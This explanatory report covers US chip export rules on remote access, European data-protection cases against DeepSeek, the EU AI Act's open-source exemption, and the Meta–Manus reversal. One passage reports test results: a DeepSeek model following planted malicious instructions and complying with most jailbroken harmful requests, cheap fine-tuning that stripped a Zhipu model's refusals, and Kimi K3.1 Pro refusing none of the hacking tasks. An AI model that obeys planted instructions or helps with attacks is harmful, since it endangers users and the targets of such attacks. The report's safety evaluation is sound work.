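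The rule requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if the person doing so knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to certain companies. These companies, or their ultimate parents, have their headquarters in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, including China. As elsewhere in export law, knowing something includes being aware that it is highly probable. The rule does not declare remote access to be an export.

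Suppose a server maker sells chips to a data centre company in Norway that has already agreed to rent most of them to a Chinese AI company. The server maker needs a licence if it knows about the agreement. If the Norwegian company instead signs the agreement a year after delivery, the Norwegian company needs the licence, even though the chips haven't moved. American rules define an in-country transfer as a change in the end user or end use of an item within a foreign country, and renting the chips to the Chinese company changes their end use.

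This legal approach is more careful than the department's June letter to Anthropic, which treated access to a model as an export. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that the rule narrows the 2009 position without entirely overturning it. The service is still not an export, but the provider may need a licence for the chips.

BIS will judge applications case by case, which is milder than the presumption of denial that Megaspeed now faces. A foreign company cannot avoid the control by building American chips into its own product. Some other export rules exempt foreign products with a small enough share of American content, but this rule does not, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

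A second control depends on the destination. Sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now requires a licence because BIS sees a higher risk that chips sent there will be diverted. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the sender reports the transaction. This exemption covers only the second control, so an American cloud company in Malaysia can receive chips without a licence for that destination but still cannot freely rent large numbers of them to a Chinese company.

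The rule also formally repealed the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights.

Data centres that already served large Chinese customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". A data centre that bought its chips lawfully and has not changed their use since may not have exported or transferred anything that BIS could penalise, but BIS can still refuse to let it have more chips. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements "contestable".

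### How many chips reach the threshold

A "significant volume" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). This measure combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it works on:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the highest number of multiply-and-add steps that the chip can theoretically perform per second, in trillions. The factor of two is there because each step contains two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Manufacturers usually count both in the advertised speed, so multiplying that speed by the bit length gives the TPP. Many data sheets also give a doubled speed for calculations that skip zeros, but TPP uses the ordinary speed. If a chip has different scores at different bit lengths, the highest score is its TPP.

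The most powerful version of Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,824 (989 × 16). A customer therefore passes the threshold of 12 million with 759 chips, or 95 servers of eight chips each.

The newer B200 performs about 2,250 trillion such operations per second, which gives a TPP of 36,000. Only 334 of these chips, or 42 servers, are needed to pass the threshold. As chips get faster, the same limit will allow fewer of them.

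A limit of 12 million TPP corresponds to 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second with 16-bit numbers. If training uses 40% of that peak, a plausible rate, a customer at the limit would need a little over a year to reach 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk. With 8-bit numbers, training might take about half as long. The threshold therefore allows useful research and the running of finished models, but makes it slow to train a large model from scratch.

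BIS counts the computing capacity a customer rents, regardless of how long the customer rents it. A customer that rents 700 H100s for two years gets far more computing done than one that rents 1,000 for a month, but only the second exceeds the limit.

### What stays outside

A data centre needs no licence under the new control to serve a Chinese customer that stays below the threshold. Older prohibitions still apply, such as those on military and missile uses. A data centre in one of the five countries may also have needed a licence to get the chips. Otherwise, a Chinese company can still rent 700 H100s in Norway much as it could before.

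It could also try renting 700 from each of several operators. The rule adds up capacity across "linked data centres", which share resources and balance their workloads over a network, but not across unconnected companies. Splitting a rental this way works well for running a finished model, since each site can serve different users. Training is harder to split because the chips have to exchange data constantly, and connecting the sites to allow this could make them count as linked.

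It is less clear how the limit applies when several Chinese companies rent from the same data centre. BIS refers to computing power for "an entity", which suggests a separate count for each customer. Morrison Foerster's description could also mean a combined total for all such customers, and the firm advises companies to comment on how computing power is added up. Ten unrelated companies with 100 H100s each would be well below the limit if counted separately but above it if counted together.

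The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show people in online shops and on social media. BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. But the same chips can train a language model. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, develops both kinds of system, so a data centre operator renting it chips for recommendations would need a way to know that the company was not using them for anything else.

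Chips that never leave the United States also seem to be outside the new control. The rule applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, and a Chinese customer using a data centre in Virginia causes none of these. The omission makes some sense, because American authorities can demand records from a company in Virginia and, if necessary, search its premises. But the 2009 advice still seems to cover that company's service.

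### Finding out who rents the chips

An inspector can count the chips in a data centre but cannot see who is using them. That information is in the operator's contracts, invoices and usage records, which BIS cannot seize abroad.

The rule therefore leaves much of the checking to companies. Data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters must carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, which includes finding out whether anyone in China or another listed country directly or indirectly owns or controls those customers. In 2009, BIS had told cloud companies that they did not even need to ask about nationality.

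BIS will get some information from licence applications and from the reports on shipments to American-owned data centres in the five countries. It can also ask the manufacturer for sales records, as it did with Nvidia in the Megaspeed case. Beyond that, it depends on companies that report their own violations, on informants and on intelligence agencies. Chinese companies sometimes disclose large leases in financial reports, but a company that wanted to hide a lease would leave it out.

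Intermediaries make this harder. A Chinese company can rent through a reseller in Singapore, which may rent from another reseller, so the data centre sees only the reseller that rents from it directly. The rule covers indirect access, and investigators can treat a data centre's wilful avoidance of the facts as knowledge. But investigators would still have to prove what a foreign company knew or avoided finding out, probably from documents in its own office.

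BIS's main threat here, as with refused inspections, is to cut off the supply of new chips. That matters less to an operator that plans to run its existing chips until they wear out.

### Objections from cloud companies and host countries

Cloud companies have long said that they do not know what their customers do. The company that wrote to BIS in 2008 said that a provider could not see the programs its customers ran. This is a good objection to the recommender exemption, which depends on what the chips are doing, but a weaker one to the rest of the rule, because a provider can hardly rent out several hundred expensive chips without knowing who pays for them. The headquarters of a well-known Chinese company are also easy to find, although an investment fund with several layers of owners may be harder to trace.

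The threshold is another likely target. A large data centre can hold tens of thousands of chips, so renting out 334 of the newer ones is a small part of its business, and checking who owns every customer of that size costs money. A higher threshold would reduce that cost. It would also make it easier to assemble a lot of computing power from a few separate rentals, so BIS has a reason to keep the threshold well below what the leading developers use.

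Providers could also lose Chinese customers to competitors that use Chinese chips. The United States would then have less influence over those customers and earn less from them. Supporters of the rule can reply that Chinese companies presumably rent abroad because they cannot get enough comparable chips at home, so losing access would slow them down until Chinese chipmakers catch up. Morgan Lewis described a heated debate in February, before this rule, over whether the controls were too weak or so strict that they made sales practically impossible.

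The five countries complain instead that an American cloud company in Malaysia can receive chips without a destination licence, while a Malaysian competitor needs one, even if neither has any Chinese customers. This looks like protectionism, and it probably does help American companies. It also has a practical reason: American authorities can act against the American company's parent at home, whereas a Malaysian company's only connection to the United States may be its supplier.

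Host governments may object even more to the penalties. BIS will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule and may respond with import restrictions, stricter licensing or a lower status in the export-control system. Singapore, which does not enforce other countries' unilateral controls, could see this as pressure to start. The United States would answer that it may decide who gets its technology and on what terms. That is a fair defence of limits on chips, but it is harder to apply to import restrictions, which could hurt exporters of unrelated goods such as furniture or palm oil.

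Companies and governments have until 19 January 2027 to send BIS their comments, and the 90-day deadline for existing customers falls four weeks later. An operator may therefore have to apply for a licence, or end a contract, before it knows whether BIS will change the threshold.

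## Chinese open-weight models: regulating what anyone can download

Chip controls may slow the training of a Chinese company's next model, but they do nothing about the models it has already published. DeepSeek became famous in January 2025, when it released the weights of its reasoning model R1. Moonshot AI, based in Beijing, released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. Anyone can download, change and run these models without asking the developer.

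Both companies also offer their models online. The DeepSeek app sends users' questions to servers in China. When someone instead runs DeepSeek's weights on a computer in Milan, nothing is sent to China, and DeepSeek may never learn of it. The data-protection authorities that acted against DeepSeek in 2025 were concerned with the app.

### Three cases against the DeepSeek app

Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, sent DeepSeek questions on 28 January 2025. The company replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market, had no plans to, and had removed its app from the Italian app stores. It also claimed that the GDPR did not apply to it. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), issued a day later, rejected that claim because the GDPR covers companies abroad that offer a service to people in the EU. The app was no longer in the stores, but the website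 still worked for people who already had accounts.

The order lists several breaches. DeepSeek's privacy policy was only in English and did not explain the legal basis for each use of personal data. The company stored the data in China without the required safeguards, had no representative in the EU, and had not properly answered the Garante's questions. The Garante told it to stop processing the data of people in Italy immediately or face fines and criminal penalties. The order has no end date, and the Garante left any decision on further measures until the end of its investigation.

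South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission got more cooperation. DeepSeek acknowledged that it had overlooked some local requirements, and new downloads stopped in February 2025. IAPP's *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles* describes this as a voluntary withdrawal, after investigators noticed the app contacting servers of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The commission found that DeepSeek had sent data to companies in China and the United States without proper consent. According to The Express Tribune (2025), DeepSeek sent text that users had typed to the Chinese cloud company Volcano Engine. DeepSeek said it had stopped sending that text on 10 April.

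The commission recommended that DeepSeek delete the text it had transferred and establish a legal basis for sending data abroad. DeepSeek accepted some of these recommendations, revised its privacy policy and published a Korean version. Downloads resumed on 28 April, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*.

In Germany, the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025), Meike Kamp, objected to DeepSeek's transfers of personal data to China. Article 46 of the GDPR allows such transfers only with safeguards that keep protection at the European level, and DeepSeek could not show her that it had them. On 6 May 2025 she asked the company to meet the requirements, end the transfers or withdraw its app from the German stores, and it did none of these. The Edge Singapore (2025) reported that she could have fined the company but decided against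 it because she could not have collected the money in China.

Instead, she reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content on 27 June, under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act. Anyone can make such a report, and the platform must consider it and reach a decision but does not have to agree. Both companies refused to block the app, according to the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection's *Jahresbericht 2025*. At the end of 2025, Kamp was preparing to challenge the refusals through the companies' internal complaints procedures, after which she might go to an out-of-court dispute body.

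| | Italy | South Korea | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main objection | Poor privacy information, no clear legal basis, data stored in China | Transfers abroad without proper consent | Transfers to China without adequate safeguards |
| DeepSeek's response | Denied that the GDPR applied | Acknowledged gaps and made some changes | Did not comply |
| Regulator's measure | Order to stop processing data of people in Italy | Corrective recommendation | Report to Apple and Google |
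| Effect on the app | DeepSeek had already withdrawn it from the stores | Withdrawn for about two months | Still in the stores at the end of 2025 |

The Berlin case also has a legal weakness. Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* argues that the GDPR's chapter on transfers does not apply and calls the use of Article 16 "shaky". The usual argument for the first point is that a "transfer" under the GDPR means one organisation passing data to another, so a person who gives data directly to a company in China has not made one. Kamp can answer that DeepSeek passes the data on to Chinese firms that process it on its behalf. Her answer is reasonable, but an app store's lawyers would be unlikely to feel obliged to resolve the question for her.

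DeepSeek cooperated most in South Korea, where it evidently wanted to keep its app available. In Italy it said it did not operate there. Even if all three regulators had got everything they asked for, people in those countries could still have downloaded the weights from elsewhere and run them.

### Personal data inside the weights

Data-protection law is relevant to the weights because a model can memorise personal data during training. The Berlin commissioner's annual report explains that removing such data may require deleting or retraining the whole model. If the developer has published the model, the removal would have to cover every copy.

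A regulator can order a company to delete a model. South Korea's regulator did so in a case about Kakao Pay, a payment service whose customers' data had gone to China unlawfully. Such an order can work when only one company has the model and the regulator knows which one. DeepSeek could obey a similar order by deleting its own files, but thousands of people who downloaded the model would still have copies.

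Organisations in Europe that run the model are more practical targets. A hospital in Hamburg that uses DeepSeek on its own servers is responsible for the patient data it enters, and the German authorities can inspect and fine it. But the main complaint against the app, that it sends data to China, would not apply to the hospital, so downloading the weights is the safer choice for this use.

### The AI Act's exemption for open-source models

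The AI Act applies to a model that a company gives away as part of a commercial activity. But Article 53 exempts providers of free and open-source models from writing technical documentation and from giving information to the firms that build on their models. Article 54 exempts them from appointing an authorised representative in the EU. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training material.

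The exemption is based on the idea that others can examine a published model for themselves. But they can learn little from the weights about what the developer trained the model on, which is a good reason to keep the summary compulsory.

To qualify for the exemption under Commission guidelines from July 2025, a provider must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model. Licences that allow only research, or that make large companies negotiate a separate commercial agreement, do not qualify. According to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which investigated Chinese models together with the House committee on China, some new Chinese licences require certain large users to negotiate such an agreement. A developer that adopts one of these licences to earn money from its biggest users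 would lose the exemption and need a representative in Europe.

The exemption also ends when a model poses systemic risk. A common estimate of the computing power used in training multiplies the number of parameters active at each step by the number of training tokens, and then by six. DeepSeek-V3, the model underneath R1, has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

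6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

This is about a third of the 10²⁵ threshold above which the Act presumes systemic risk, so V3 and R1 probably qualify for the exemption if their licences meet its terms. Both were also on the market before August 2025, so DeepSeek has until August 2027 to meet the duties that the exemption doesn't remove.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is too recent for that grace period. If its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, Moonshot had to notify the Commission within two weeks. The Commission can also put a model in the systemic-risk class because of its capabilities, even if its training used fewer operations. Moonshot would then have the stricter duties, including reporting incidents, although it cannot see what people do with downloaded copies.

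The AI Office could demand documents from Moonshot, and the Commission could fine it or, under Article 93, request the model's withdrawal. Moonshot could comply with that request by deleting its own download page. A fine might matter to Moonshot if it earns much from European customers of its online service, but otherwise the Commission would have the same difficulty as the Berlin commissioner.

It is unclear whether the AI Office has questioned any Chinese developer. Its requests in August went to more than 30 companies, some in Asia, but the Commission did not name them. Chinese companies are the obvious candidates because they make most of the widely used Asian models. None of them was on the Commission's first list of signatories to the code of practice in 2025, and the Office has said it will question companies that have not signed more often than signatories.

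### Who is responsible for a modified model

Many people change a model after downloading it. By March 2026, Alibaba's Qwen models had more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face, according to *Two Loops* (2026), a study for the USCC, which advises the US Congress on China. If everyone who made a small change became a provider under the AI Act, the AI Office would have too many providers to contact.

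Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model therefore becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification used more than a third of the computing power of the original training. Its duties then cover only what it changed. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others.

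This could affect companies such as Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. Anysphere built its Composer 2 model on a base model from Moonshot. If Anysphere's own training used more than a third as much computing power as Moonshot's, Anysphere would be the provider of Composer 2 in the EU. The AI Office could then question Anysphere, an American company with European customers.

The threshold works badly for cheap, dangerous changes. According to the House report, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), it cost an estimated $4,400 to cut the refusal rate for harmful requests of a model from the Chinese company Zhipu from about 95% to between 3% and 6%. At $2 an hour for an H100 chip running at 40% of its peak speed, $4,400 pays for roughly 3 × 10²¹ operations, a tenth of even the lower default threshold. Whoever removed the safeguards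 would not become the model's provider, although other laws would still apply to what they did with it.

Developers can also try to keep their models out of the EU. Tencent, another Chinese company, has released models under a licence that excludes the EU, the UK and South Korea. If a company builds such a model into a product for the European market anyway, the guidelines treat that company as the model's provider. The AI Office then has a company it can regulate, provided it can find out which model the product uses.

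### Why American export law leaves published weights alone

BIS's regulations exclude "published" technology and software, meaning anything made available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. It would make little sense to require a licence to send a foreigner a file that anyone can already download. An American company can therefore publish a model's weights without a licence.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 kept this exclusion, so its licence requirement for weights would have applied only to closed models. It also exempted closed models less capable than the best open one, since controlling them would have achieved little. As open models improved, the rule would have controlled fewer closed ones. The Trump administration never enforced the rule, and BIS has now repealed it.

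As with the EU's export controls, a company might have needed a licence to send its weights to one partner abroad but not to publish them. Commercial interest was the main thing stopping companies from publishing, because giving away their best model makes it harder to charge for access.

The exclusion is part of BIS's own regulations, so the agency could probably narrow it on its own, but courts might object on First Amendment grounds. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export controls on encryption, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The case for protecting weights is weaker, because nobody can learn an idea by reading billions of numbers, but the question is unsettled.

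US export controls don't stop Americans from downloading Kimi K3.1 Pro, because that is an import. Even when BIS puts a Chinese developer on the Entity List, as it did with Zhipu, the listing restricts what the developer may receive from the United States, not what Americans may download from it.

The Commerce Department has a separate power to prohibit dealings in information technology from "foreign adversaries", which it used in 2024 to ban sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. A ban on Chinese weights might be harder to defend, because the statute behind this power does not let the president regulate the import of "informational materials". Judges relied partly on that exception in 2020 when they blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok. A company that had downloaded a free model could argue that the exception covers model weights too.

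### What the government testers found

American officials have based much of their case against Chinese models on CAISI's tests. In September 2025 CAISI reported that agents running on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks than those running on leading American models. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly harmful requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) cites a CAISI test in which a DeepSeek model agreed to every request for help with hacking and online scams, including help hijacking webcams.

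CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which wants American companies to win this market, so its comparisons deserve some caution. CAISI tested Kimi K3 jointly with the British AI Security Institute, and that result was less alarming. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes one of the tests, ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2%.

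That was in July. In October The Next Web reported, in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, that Moonshot had removed material on cyberattacks from the new model's training to limit misuse. This lowered the model's score on one hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still well above its predecessor's 33%.

On 8 December the British institute published its own results, summarised in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro did as well as Claude Mythos 5 at breaking into the institute's new simulated company networks. It refused none of the tasks, and the testers did not have to modify it. A successful attack cost about $42. These were simulations, and the result does not mean the two models are equally capable at everything else.

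In June the US government had required a licence to give any foreigner access to Mythos 5. Within six months, people anywhere could download a model that matched it in these tests. The restriction could not keep such capabilities scarce for long, but it may still have been worthwhile because it gave defenders some time to fix their software.

Outside testing matters more for open models because their developers often do little testing themselves. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one met all four of the evaluation practices they propose, and most met none. MacCarthy (2026) notes in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the American government's voluntary safety review apparently leaves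 out open-weight models. A developer can't correct an open model once people have downloaded it, as it could a closed one, so testing is only really useful before release.

### The federal ban and the House report

The US government is on firmer legal ground when it decides what its own agencies may use. On 19 October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security published an order, with a cover dated 24 July, that requires federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and stop buying them. EconoTimes' *DHS Order Extends DeepSeek Restrictions to Third-Party Products* (2026) reports that the order also covers products and services other companies developed with DeepSeek's technology.

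The department's reasons included DeepSeek's servers in China and the chance that the Chinese government could obtain sensitive data, according to *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban* (Chan, 2026). These are good reasons to keep the app off an official's phone, but weaker reasons to ban an American product that runs the weights on American servers. The concern there would have to be how the model behaves, so CAISI's finding about planted instructions would be more relevant. *China slams US' ban of DeepSeek from government systems* (Global Times, 2026) reported that China's commerce ministry accused Washington of overstretching the concept of national security and promised "all necessary measures" in response to any action that substantively harmed China's interests.

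A month later, the Republican chairmen of the two House committees published their report. It examined three companies:

- Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen on American infrastructure. One of them is part of an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day.
- Anysphere's use of Moonshot's model became public only after an independent developer had worked it out.
- DoorDash, a food delivery company, had put 25 families of Chinese models to more than trivial use, meaning at least $5,000 in computing and running costs.

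In the parts of the report that Bot Mutiny read, the chairmen did not accuse any of the companies of breaking the law. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid for the models or had a contract with their developers. This is the main difficulty for a regulator, because there may be no invoice, contract or customs declaration to show that an American company uses a Chinese model.

Chinese models also accounted for 41% of downloads on the leading website for open models over the preceding year, according to the report. Downloads are an imperfect measure of use, because one company may download a model many times while another may download it once and serve millions of customers. The chairmen also say that the use of these models is hard to track.

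The chairmen compare the situation with Huawei and ZTE, whose cheap equipment spread through American phone networks until Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The comparison is only partly convincing, because companies can replace a model without replacing hardware. DoorDash told the committees that replacing a Chinese model inside a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most other uses almost immediately. The chairmen are right, though, that a derivative can pass through several products under new names, so its users may not know they have anything to replace.

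Their 12 recommendations include a ban on Chinese models in federal systems, federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). They also want an American open-weight programme, a standard for recording where a model comes from, and an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product. The last two may be the most useful. The order against DeepSeek already covers products built with its technology, but an agency can enforce that only if suppliers know and disclose what they have used.

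The report is not binding, and both chairmen will lose their posts when Democrats take over the House in January. But in September Congress was already advancing a bill to compete with Chinese models by promoting American open models and publicising the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

### Whom regulators can still reach

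Nobody can recall open weights once they are released, but regulators can still have some control over their use because most people who use a large model depend on companies that a regulator can find.

For example, authorities in the US and Europe could order Hugging Face, which hosts the models, to remove one if they had the legal power to do so. Copies would remain on private computers and Chinese websites, but the removal would still stop casual users. Businesses would be reluctant to rely on a file from an unknown source that somebody may have tampered with.

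Cloud companies matter because the most capable models need expensive hardware. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, the weights fill 500 gigabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a user needs at least seven to load the model, and most people will rent them or use somebody else's service. A government could require cloud companies to test the Chinese models they offer, or to watch for signs of hacking. But a customer who rents bare servers can load any model, and the provider may not be able to see which one. Smaller models run on an ordinary computer without any cloud company being involved.

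Business users are easier still to regulate. European rules on hiring software will apply from December 2027, whether the underlying model comes from California or Hangzhou. A bank or hospital has an address, managers who fear fines, and often its own regulator that can ask which models it uses. Public buyers are the easiest to regulate because a government can write its requirements into its contracts.

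These measures work on people who want to obey the law, and criminals are the hardest to reach. The House report describes break-ins at several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. A procurement ban or a bill of materials would not have stopped that attacker, but the banks' own security and an ordinary police investigation might have.

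### Openness and its risks

The most obvious argument for open models is cost. Lindy.ai, a San Francisco startup, was spending more on Anthropic's models than on the salaries of over two dozen employees. When it moved to DeepSeek-V4, the cost of running its service fell to a tenth, according to *As Washington restricts Chinese AI technology* (Li, 2026). The article appeared in Beijing Review, a Chinese state magazine, but the figures come from the startup's founder, who gave them to American public radio. In July, 179 American founders and companies asked the White House to preserve access to open-weight models, including foreign ones, and to address specific risks with safeguards. Even the House chairmen acknowledged in a letter to DoorDash that such models can offer lower costs and more customisation (House Select Committee on China, *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese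 AI*, 2026).

Open-weight models also give companies more control. A company that runs a model itself decides where its data goes, and no supplier or foreign government can switch the model off. Anthropic's customers lacked that protection when the American order shut them out in June. An industry letter that Microsoft (2026) published in August argues that open-source software gave American institutions a shared foundation and more control over their technology, and that open models could do the same.

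Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that open models are not inherently less secure than closed ones, and that American rules penalising them would leave leadership in open models to other countries. The argument about leadership is persuasive, because a strict American rule would bind American developers and leave China's Moonshot free to publish. The argument about security depends on what security means. Outsiders can examine an open model for flaws and repair their own copy, but its developer cannot block a criminal from using it, notice an attack in progress or correct every copy. Anthropic can at least attempt all three with its closed model Mythos.

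The case for limits is therefore weak for a model that summarises customer complaints and strongest for the few models whose misuse could do exceptional harm. A government could require developers to test those few before publishing the weights, and to withhold the weights if the risk is too high. The EU's rules on systemic risk are a rough beginning. Enforcing such a rule against Chinese developers, though, would depend on their wanting to sell in Europe, and once the weights are published anywhere, anyone can download them.

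China's government has the most direct power over DeepSeek and Moonshot before they release a model. It has so far encouraged open models, and its State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". According to the House report, Beijing has reportedly also considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

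## Manus: China's control over AI technology that leaves the country

On 27 April 2026 China's government ordered the American company Meta to undo its purchase of Manus, a Singapore-based company. Manus makes an AI agent that browses the internet, analyses data and writes reports on its own. Its founders are Chinese, and engineers in Beijing developed the first version of the agent. Several Chinese ministries share the job of keeping important know-how in the country, whereas the EU has hardly any rules on the AI that its companies sell abroad.

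### How Meta bought Manus and had to give it back

Xiao Hong founded Manus. According to Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*, the early work took place at Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology, founded in April 2022, and a Singapore company called Butterfly Effect followed around 2023. Manus launched its AI agent in March 2025, and the American venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment that spring. That summer, the company moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore and closed most of its Chinese operations. By December it had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco.

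On 29 December 2025 Manus announced that it was joining Meta. Press estimates of the price range from $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Meta promised that there would be "no continuing Chinese ownership interests in Manus" and that Manus would stop operating in China, as OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) recounts. The Chinese authorities then acted in stages:

- On 8 January 2026 the commerce ministry said it would examine whether the purchase complied with Chinese law. Days earlier the Financial Times had reported that officials were asking whether moving staff and technology to Singapore had itself required an export licence, according to EqualOcean's *China Reviews Meta’s $2bn Acquisition of AI Platform Manus*.
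- In March the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had interviewed two Manus executives and advised them not to leave China for the time being. The commerce ministry said on 2 April that it was not aware of this.
- On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, announced the order in a single sentence, without reasons.
- By 12 June Meta had cut its operational and data links with Manus, Lee (2026), in *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny*, reported. Manus's original investors were planning to buy the company back for $2 billion, according to Mullick (2026), in *Meta faces $2 billion buyback as China orders reversal*.
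- On 11 August Manus told its users that it was becoming independent again. It would delete data that some of them had generated since 29 December, and they had until 23 August to make copies, as *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026) reported.

The cut-off date for the deleted data suggests that Meta had owned Manus since the day of the announcement, and that China was therefore reversing a completed purchase. Some lawyers instead describe the deal as a proposed acquisition.

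Manus is now independent under its original founders. In October it raised more than $500 million from investors including Tencent, and it plans to hire in China as well as abroad, according to China Money Network's *Manus Secures Over $500 Million Funding Post China’s Rejection of Meta’s Acquisition* (2026).

### Which ministry controls what

When the commerce ministry announced its examination in January, it said it would check compliance with laws on export control, technology trade, outbound investment, data transfers and cross-border mergers. It never announced that Manus had broken any of them. The April order is based on different rules, which govern the security review of foreign investment. Two more sets of rules took effect after the order.

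| Rules | What they control | Who applies them | Role in the Manus case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign investment security review, since 2021 | Foreign investment in sensitive Chinese businesses | An office inside the NDRC; the NDRC and the commerce ministry lead jointly | Basis of the order |
| Export Control Law | Military items, and dual-use goods and technology | Commerce ministry, through its Security and Control Bureau | On the January list; no finding |
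| Technology export regulations and catalogue | Listed technologies | Commerce ministry; it issues the catalogue with the science ministry | On the January list; no finding |
| Outbound investment provisions, since July 2026 | Chinese investment abroad, including later sales | NDRC and commerce ministry, with other agencies | Not yet in force; older rules were on the January list |
| Exit and entry rules, since September 2026 | Travel by people who break technology export rules | Authorities under the State Council, China's cabinet | Not yet in force |

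*The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026) explains how the security review works. A foreign investor must notify the office before it takes control of a Chinese business in a field such as key technologies or important internet services. An investor with less than half the shares can still have control if it can materially influence the company's decisions, staff, finances or technology. The three stages of a review last up to 15, 30 and 60 business days, about five months in total, and the office can extend the last one. It can approve a deal, attach conditions or prohibit it. An investor that has already completed a prohibited purchase must restore the previous situation.

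The companies cannot appeal the order or challenge it in court, because Article 35 of the Foreign Investment Law makes security review decisions final. Chambers notes that companies can consult the office before a review, then answer its questions and change their plans during it. It infers that the order probably followed failed talks. That is possible, but the authorities have not published anything about such talks.

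The number of people who work on these reviews does not seem to be public. This case probably did not need many, because the deal was in the news worldwide and the companies had to carry out the separation themselves. A ten-person team that quietly moves its code to Singapore would be much harder to notice. Zhong Lun's *China's Export Control Landscape in the First Half of 2026* describes a reporting channel for strategic minerals that the commerce ministry set up in June 2026. People who use it may be rewarded. The channel also covers technology that leaves through hiring or joint research, but it does not cover AI.

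### The AI entries in the technology catalogue

The catalogue divides technologies into prohibited ones, which may not leave China, and restricted ones, which need an export licence. Exporting includes selling or licensing a technology, providing technical services, and contributing technology to a foreign firm in return for shares.

Most of the AI entries are under "information processing technology", in the translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They restrict speech recognition, speech synthesis and AI "interactive interface technology", but only when specialised for Chinese or the languages of China's ethnic minorities. The interface entry used to apply to any language, but a draft amendment from December 2022 limited it to these languages, as Akin Gump's *The Ministry of Commerce published a draft amendment* (2022) records. Another entry covers technology that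 learns users' preferences from large amounts of data and recommends content to them.

The catalogue therefore does not restrict AI in general. An agent that plans and carries out tasks for customers abroad does not clearly match any of these entries, though parts of its software might. Zhou thinks the deal raised serious concerns under the technology export rules, but says the need for a licence depends on whether Manus's technology was in the catalogue. This uncertainty may explain why the government relied on the security review, under which officials can prohibit a deal if they find that it affects national security, without having to identify a listed technology.

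The Export Control Law resembles its American counterpart more closely. The commerce ministry keeps its own list of foreign companies and added ten American ones in June 2026. In January it banned exports of dual-use items for military use in Japan. The ban also applies to Chinese goods that pass through third countries, much as American rules do to chips.

### A claim based on where the technology came from

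Chinese law defines foreign investment as investment that a foreigner makes in China "directly or indirectly". Meta had bought a company in Singapore. If that company's group still owned a business in China in December 2025, the order is easy to explain, because Meta had indirectly bought a Chinese business and many governments review such purchases. The group's exact structure is not public, but Xiao still held 28% of the Beijing company in early 2025.

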